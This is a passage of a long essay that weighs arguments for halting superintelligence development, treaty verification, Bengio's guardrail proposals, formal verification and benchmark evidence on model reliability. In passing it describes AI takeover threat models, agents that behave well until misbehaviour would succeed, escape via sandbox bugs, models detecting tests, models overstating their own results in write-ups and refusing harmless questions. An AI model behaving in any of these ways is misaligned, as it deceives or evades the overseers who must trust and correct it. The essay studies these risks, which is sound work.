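Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth, and they want the world to stop trying to build one. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim in full before assessing it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, also thinks today's safeguards fall short, but he would build a different kind of AI.

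### The argument for stopping

The book's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI system's aims.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have both reason and ability to get rid of people.
3. Once a system is that capable, nobody can correct it after a failure.
4. So the first serious failure may be the last.

*Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, sums up the first premise as "Grown, Not Crafted". Many different aims can produce the same good scores in training, as with the agent that learned to go to a place instead of collecting a coin. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which rewarded human ancestors for finding energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Experiments on whether alignment training generalises have had mixed results, so the premise is at least a fair description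 of the risk.

The second premise doesn't require malice. People have wiped out many species without hating them, because they wanted the land. A superintelligence that wanted energy and materials for almost any purpose might treat people the same way, or remove them because they could interfere.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the book's website, explains the third. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must still hold afterwards, in conditions where they could never fully test it. People who lose control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt, whereas a company whose invoice agent pays a bill twice can fix the agent and try again.

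### Whether gradual progress allows correction

Critics often reply that AI will improve gradually, so developers can find and fix problems in weaker systems. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, a defender of the argument answers with a story about a city that raises a baby dragon. The dragon will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. However slowly it grows, there will be a first day when it could do so, and whatever its keepers learned from the baby must still work on that day.

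The defender supposes that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to defeat people. Researchers might see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. Even without surprises, if researchers had a fix for each of the 24 problems, each fix had an independent 95% chance of working, and a single failure was fatal, their chance of survival would be 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

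A critic in the same discussion accepts that there will be a first critical try, but not that people will probably fail it. The critic argues that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who predicts failure has to say which change in conditions would break the fix. One change does frighten the critic, which is that an AI working against its developers might behave well only until misbehaviour would succeed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the thread, agrees that alignment must work on the first critical try, but says that people can learn from experiments and failures before then.

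The critic is right that this part of the argument doesn't establish near-certain doom. The 95% in the calculation above could as easily be 99.9%, which would raise the chance of survival to about 98%, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly calls the book's core argument much weaker than its authors claim. But a weaker argument can still support stopping. One commenter thinks that spending three years with AI at roughly human level, before building AI far beyond it, would make a takeover about a third as likely. That would cut a 60% risk to 20%, a large improvement but still far more risk than an aviation regulator would accept.

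Gradual progress also helps only if people respond to the failures they see. The defender asks why the failures of existing models have not already led to a halt while researchers look for better techniques. This is probably the hardest question in the thread, because it concerns what developers do under competition rather than what they could learn.

### What each proposal would prohibit

People who want to stop AI development mean different things by it. The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with 71,390 signatures. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

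In August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development themselves and warned that senators would act if they did not. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes in detail.

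Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not policy experts and point lawmakers to a draft treaty by MIRI's governance researchers. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls this draft a starting point. Most of the treaty's limits, set out in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, asks for the least. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he calls for leading companies to agree, at a minimum, not to use powerful internal models to speed up the development of new ones.

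| Proposal | What it would prohibit | When the prohibition would end |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence; for now, also work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new Department of AI has its staff and has set rules |
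| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, post-training above 10²³, and research that leads towards superintelligence | No fixed date |
| Coxon's minimum | Using powerful internal models to speed up AI development | No date given |

The statement would not restrict any current model, and it has no test for when a system counts as superintelligent. Under the bill, a system qualifies if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

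Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to deceive humans. Frontier models can already deceive humans, so if read strictly, the bill could ban many systems that people use now, although Casar says it would not pause all AI.

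Coxon's reasons are closer to Amodei's than his resignation suggests. He told TIME that AI is speeding up and is not under control, and that the Hugging Face break-in had made an escape seem plausible. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now know when they are being tested, and that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Common Dreams, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that he thinks no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks without government action or a coordinated slowdown. At minimum, then, he wants a form of pacing, the milder proposal, though Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* adds that he thinks extreme circumstances might require a temporary halt.

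Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the researcher's original post named no law, project or decision that anyone could act on. This complaint is fair, and the lack of detail limits the resignation's value as evidence about Anthropic's conduct. The resignation is better evidence of the researcher's sincerity, since he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress testing at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

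### Whether anyone could verify a ban

A treaty does little if a government can break it secretly, so MIRI proposes monitoring AI chips, because most of them pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site.

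The limit is so low because a fairly small number of chips could reach the banned amount of computation. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty's monitoring begins, and five years to reach the banned 10²⁴. About 160 chips, costing some $5 million, could reach the banned level in six months. That many chips would fit in an ordinary building, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and find those already sold. The treaty also relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and national intelligence agencies.

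A run of 10²⁴ operations is modest, since GPT-4 used more than ten times as many. But training methods improve, and if their efficiency tripled every year, a run of that size would after four years match one 81 times larger today (3⁴). The treaty therefore lets its technical body lower the thresholds, and it restricts research into more efficient training, although research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents the case for a treaty and acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

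The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that detecting violations would not be enough, because every state would be tempted to defect and nobody could force a large one to comply. It argues that a pause that did work would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide. MIRI accepts some of these drawbacks. Its draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on sites developing superintelligence. A threat to strike a nuclear power would be either not credible or extremely dangerous.

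A weakness of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is that it would bind American companies at once, while the government was still seeking agreements abroad. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass Congress. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can agree, but inspectors could check compliance with that treaty by counting missiles, which they can't do with ideas for training a model.

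A ban on very large training runs looks enforceable for some years if the United States and China both want it, but much less so after that. MIRI itself says the treaty would provide "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

### An AI that explains but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

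A Scientist AI would differ from a chatbot without tools in how it treats text. A language model learns to continue text and then to produce answers that score well. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as something a person wrote for a reason. The sentence might be true, or the writer might be mistaken or lying. If many people wrote the same falsehood, the system would try to explain why they wrote it instead of repeating it as an answer.

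The most immediate use of the Scientist AI would be as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the mathematics. Its guardrail uses the estimate from the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the evidence, rather than an average over all theories.

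Suppose a supplier emails the invoice agent with new bank details. The guardrail gives a 96% probability to the theory that the email is genuine, in which case paying has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. It gives 4% to the theory that a fraudster sent it, in which case the chance is 95%. The average risk is

0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 3.9%.

A guardrail that blocked actions with an average risk above 5% would let the payment through. The cautious version would use the 95% risk given by the fraud theory and block the payment. As long as the true theory is among those still treated as plausible, the real risk can't be higher than this version's estimate.

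This would cause many false alarms, since 96% of such emails would be genuine. The guarantee also fails if nobody has thought of the true theory. Exact calculations over all plausible theories would take far too much computation, so a real system would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues list turning the theory into a practical guardrail as an open problem. Someone would also have to define harm before the guardrail could estimate its probability.

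### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives that definition a formal place. It describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

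For the invoice agent, the world model could describe how payments change the company's bank balance. The specification could require that the balance never fall below next month's wages, and the verifier would have to prove that no sequence of payments the agent can make would break that rule. The approach is very attractive because the proof would hold whether the agent made mistakes or pursued aims the company didn't intend, so nobody would have to work out the agent's intentions.

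But the proof applies only to the world model. If the bank charged a fee that the model left out, the balance could fall below the limit even though the proof was valid.

### What a proof about software covers

Programmers have used this kind of reasoning, called formal verification, for decades. Testing a program shows only that it worked on the inputs someone tried. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover all of them at once because it is based on what each line of code does.

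The difficulty with verifying software has been the labour it takes. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools.

AI has made some of this work take much less effort. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. When Claude found bugs that made a property false, it sometimes had to repair the code first. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic's account of the project, discusses a library for RISC-V chips. The proof for that library shows that test programs that run one task at a time cannot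 crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The value of a proof depends on the property it covers. The seL4 proof showed that the code did everything a detailed specification required, whereas a program proved free of memory errors could still give the wrong answer every time. Proofs of simple properties that take little work would be welcome, but they would not replace a project like seL4.

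Verified software could improve existing safeguards. The sandboxes that contain agents during tests are programs, and an agent can exploit their bugs. Proving that a sandbox lacks certain kinds of bugs would help no matter how clever the agent was, but it would not help if someone configured the sandbox badly or gave the agent a password.

### Why nobody can prove "causes no harm"

The statement "This program never reads memory outside its own area" has an exact meaning because the programming language defines what each instruction does and the chip's manual defines what memory is. Every possible run of the program therefore either breaks the rule or doesn't.

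"This agent causes no harm" can't be defined in terms of a program's memory alone, because memory contains numbers, none of which stands for harm. Defining it would also require a model of everything the agent's actions might affect, including people who read its messages. Even models of computers are incomplete. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit side effects inside processors. Most models of how programs run leave out these effects, so a program could leak secrets despite a flawless proof based on such a model.

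People also disagree about what harm is. Chemotherapy injures patients to save them, and a good product can bankrupt a competitor. A specification that forbade all injury and loss would forbid almost everything unless it made an exception for justified harm, and "justified" would then need a mathematical definition. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that writing specifications is hard, and narrow ones are the obvious starting point. An engineer can specify that a robot arm stops when anyone comes within a metre. But narrow specifications help little with a general-purpose agent, which is useful because it can do things nobody listed in advance.

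In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in the way formal verification requires. He seems right about biology and politics. Progress in verifying software would not weaken his argument about those fields, because models and specifications are easiest to write for software.

### Whether agents would win anyway

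A safer design only helps if developers use it. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only give advice. Customers would rather have their invoices paid than get advice on how to pay them. An agent can also learn faster, because it chooses what to try next.

Someone might be able to turn a Scientist AI into an agent without building a new system, whatever its designers intended. They could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer with ordinary scaffolding, and ask again. Bengio's guardrail is partly an answer to this, since it lets companies keep their agents and adds a check. But the check would need abilities comparable to those of the most capable agents to understand their plans. It would also slow the agents down and block some useful actions, so a company that left it out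 would have a faster product.

Bengio's version of this view therefore needs some of what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. Unless the safer design turns out to be cheaper or better, only a rule that binds every developer would stop agents without guardrails from winning customers. The rule would have to define an adequate guardrail and give someone the power to inspect it. It could let some frontier training continue, so it is a smaller demand than a worldwide ban, but the same governments would still have to agree to it.

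## How reliable current models are

Researchers can measure how often current models make mistakes, unlike much of what divides Yudkowsky and Soares from their critics. Error rates vary widely, even for a single model. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics but failed more than half of a set of knowledge-work tasks. The variation comes partly from the tasks and partly from what counts as success, which can mean getting a task right once, getting it right every time, or recognising when to leave it to someone else.

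### Agents that are more accurate but not much more dependable

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

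The twelve metrics calculated from these runs fall into four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency includes whether an agent succeeds each time, follows similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

The robustness metrics are ratios. For example, an agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right as originally worded and 68 right after rewording scores 68/80 = 0.85.

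Predictability is less obvious. After each task, the agent rates its confidence, *c*, from 0 to 1. The outcome, *y*, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The main score, based on a standard measure called the Brier score, is

1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)².

A separate calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, across groups of tasks with similar confidence. Suppose two agents each pay eight of ten invoices correctly:

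| | Confidence on the 8 correct payments | Confidence on the 2 wrong payments | Calibration | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Agent B | 95% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the two bad payments. With agent B, a clerk who checked only the low-confidence payments would catch both. Recent models are better calibrated, but many still resemble agent A. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks the agent was least confident about worked no better than setting aside tasks at random.

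Reliability lags accuracy on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, though by less than the raw scores suggest. The least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has an overall reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. Part of this contrast is because an agent that starts at 0.69 has less room to improve. The most accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 76% smaller than the least accurate agent's in accuracy and 52% smaller in reliability. The GAIA results are more worrying, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

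Larger models generally did better than smaller ones on calibration, robustness and safety, but they were often less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which matters if an agent will be paying invoices. The agent with the second-highest overall reliability broke a rule in 6% of its tasks but still scored 0.97 for safety, because the formula multiplies that rate by the average severity of the violations. At the same rate, an agent paying invoices would break a rule on 60 of every 1,000.

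Measuring reliability is error-prone. In an earlier version of the study, a mistake in the consistency formula gave a zero to any task whose five runs did not all end the same way. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. The final version corrects both problems, but it still covers only two benchmarks, and the newest models it tested already have successors.

### Easy questions and sixteen chances to fail

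One objection is that reliability will follow once accuracy is high enough, since a model that is always right is also consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models with near-perfect accuracy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, whose members differ in details such as names or layout. At least one model had failed each question in trials between May and July 2026.

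Eighteen models answered each question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each question, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
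| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on whole families, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra had had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would have got only about 70% of families right (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong every time and half to questions on which its answers varied.

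Repeated failures should be easier to plan around if someone can find them in advance, but finding them turned out to be difficult. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same family, and most families with any failure had just one troublesome question. A company that tests its invoice agent on one layout may therefore learn less than it expects about a nearly identical layout.

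However, different models tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while models had little trouble with the other three. In such cases, a second model would be a poor check on the first.

Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, the share of mathematical and symbolic families that it got entirely right rose from 55% to 98%. On vision, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. Companies can apparently make models much more reliable on text by using more computation, but this helps much less with scanned documents.

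### What a hallucination rate counts

A model that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer, although the usual way of marking tests has rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess wrongly instead. This benchmark covers subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the firm defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

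The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. Suppose two models face 1,000 questions and give no partial answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 400 | 180 | 420 | 30% | 31% |

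Model B has half the hallucination rate but makes three times as many false statements. The rate measures how often a model answers falsely, rather than admitting it doesn't know, when it lacks the answer. A buyer also needs to know how often the model lacks the answer.

Among current frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since 21% of questions are not answered correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 ÷ 21). Artificial Analysis reports a similar rate, 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

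Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark because it knows so much, even though it often guesses when it doesn't know. Whether this guessing is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, 79 right and 12 wrong answers would come to 79 − (9 × 12) = −29, and the user would be better off with a model that answered nothing.

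Even so, progress has been fast. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which meant it answered about half of all questions wrongly. The 2026 version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Before that change, the firm reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

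### Physics, office work and voting

The most impressive recent result is from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by experts. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. With access to the web and software tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The graders at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. No model solved the remaining problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve.

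Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the problems and wrongly dismissed two as impossible. Each agent attempted the set only once, and Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra would succeed again on the same problems. Even so, a physicist with a well-defined calculation to do now has good reason to try a model first.

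The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did far worse on a leaderboard of 122 knowledge-work tasks run by the company Snorkel AI. It passed 42.6% of them, while the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra's average score was 73.1%, so it probably did much of the work correctly even on tasks it failed. Partly correct work is useful to someone who will finish the job, but an agent that works alone may deliver something incomplete.

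Research without a known answer is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both write-ups overstated the results. The overstatement is more serious than the failure for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a manager who read only the write-up would not have known anything was wrong.

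Chatbots get many questions about voting wrong, even though answering them takes no special expertise. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Voting rules change and vary by place, so a model can easily repeat a rule that is out of date. A voter who relies on the wrong deadline may not find out until it is too late to vote.

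### Comparing models with people

A model's error rate means little unless it is compared with that of the alternative, usually a person. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which groups questions into families, people working with only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models score on a single try. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, and only families whose original question was solved by at least three of four people. They also didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows whether people would beat the models' 86% on the stricter measure of repeated tries.

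People and models also fail on different things. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where the models struggled. This makes a human reviewer more useful than one would expect from the error rates alone. But reviewers still have to notice the mistakes, which can be small. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Reviewers would also usually get no warning, because OpenAI's models expressed doubt in only 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

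The most useful figure for anyone deploying a model is the number of errors that nobody catches. Suppose a clerk gets 4% of invoices wrong and a colleague catches 90% of those mistakes, which leaves 4 errors in every 1,000 invoices. If an agent gets only 1% wrong, but the colleague has come to trust it and catches only 30% of its mistakes, 7 errors remain, so the company makes more incorrect payments even though the agent is more accurate than the clerk.

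### Medicine, with doctors and with patients

Medical trials show that a model's reliability depends heavily on who is using it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they liked.

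When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them, and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always act on a correct suggestion. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Higher medical exam scores wouldn't show this improvement, since the older models already did well when tested alone.

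Doctors seem to benefit more than members of the public. In a randomised trial of 92 doctors, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues found that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on written cases than those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. This doesn't justify leaving the doctor out, because the cases already included the examination findings and other relevant details, and members of the public went wrong in supplying that information.

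Evidence from real clinics is more valuable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that reviewed their notes and decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. OpenAI helped run the study, so a replication would be useful. But the study rightly counted the errors that remained after clinicians had responded to the tool's warnings. The tool's role was also modest, since the clinicians still made every decision and could ignore a bad warning.

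### Law, with and without checks

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, or without AI. Both systems made the students faster on most tasks and improved their work. Students with o1-preview also handed in some invented material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much of it as those without AI. Access to legal sources seems to have helped, though the participants were students, not practising lawyers with clients to protect.

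In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how little an accuracy score can reveal about a model working alone. They tested a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. Two legal experts looked for serious failures, such as an invented citation, a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, or a confident answer to a question that lacked a crucial fact. The researchers then added safeguards one at a time. The most thorough version checked that its sources applied to the tenant's situation and supported each claim, and it could ask for more information, decline to answer or refer the tenant to someone else.

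| | Basic version | With all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Responses with a serious failure | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Right choice of whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 68.3% | 88.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, while serious failures fell by almost three-quarters. Two intermediate versions had the same accuracy (83.7%) but serious failure rates of 11.7% and 8.0%.

The improvement came without a better model, which is encouraging for people who favour safeguards. But 5.7% is still about one response in 18, and a tenant who needs to ask about a deadline is unlikely to notice a wrong one. Liang and colleagues supplied the questions, and no tenants took part. If tenants leave out important facts as often as the participants in the medical trial did, the system will have to ask for them, but it still chose the wrong kind of response to about one question in nine.

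## Whether testing can show that serious failures are rare

Liang and colleagues needed only 300 questions to measure a serious failure rate of 5.7% because such failures were common. If their system had made no serious errors on those questions, its true failure rate could still have been about 1%, or one tenant in a hundred. Showing that a failure is rarer than that takes more testing, and for the rarest and worst failures, the testing required soon becomes impractical.

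### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each task with the same probability, *p*, and that the failures are independent. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After a clean run, statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05, so the upper bound is

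*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

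A company that processes 1,000 invoices a month would need 250 years to run three million through its agent. If the agent failed once in that time, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need 4.7 million invoices to make the same claim.

A model that fails on average once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure. A model ten times more reliable still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Developers who want to pass such a test therefore have to build a model that fails much less often than they hope to claim.

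### Why aircraft engineers could not rely on testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to certify aircraft software by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

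Fixing bugs as testing reveals them doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

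Having several programs vote could make serious failures much rarer if the programs failed independently. Three separately written programs that each failed once in 1,000 flights would then all fail together only once in a billion flights. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Independence would be a particularly poor assumption for language models, which often fail on the same questions.

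In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Regulators still allow software on aircraft because they also consider how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed it, but nobody can review a language model's weights line by line.

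Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even their aircraft target would take only about 16 months. The exception was little help with flight controls, which process at least ten inputs a second, but it fits language models fairly well. A developer could run 10,000 copies of an invoice agent at once, and each copy would need to process only 300 invoices for the total to reach three million.

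Someone would then have to check whether each payment was right. At a minute per payment, that would take one clerk about 25 years. Software could check them faster, but then the bound would cover only the failures it can detect.

### What 270 million miles can show

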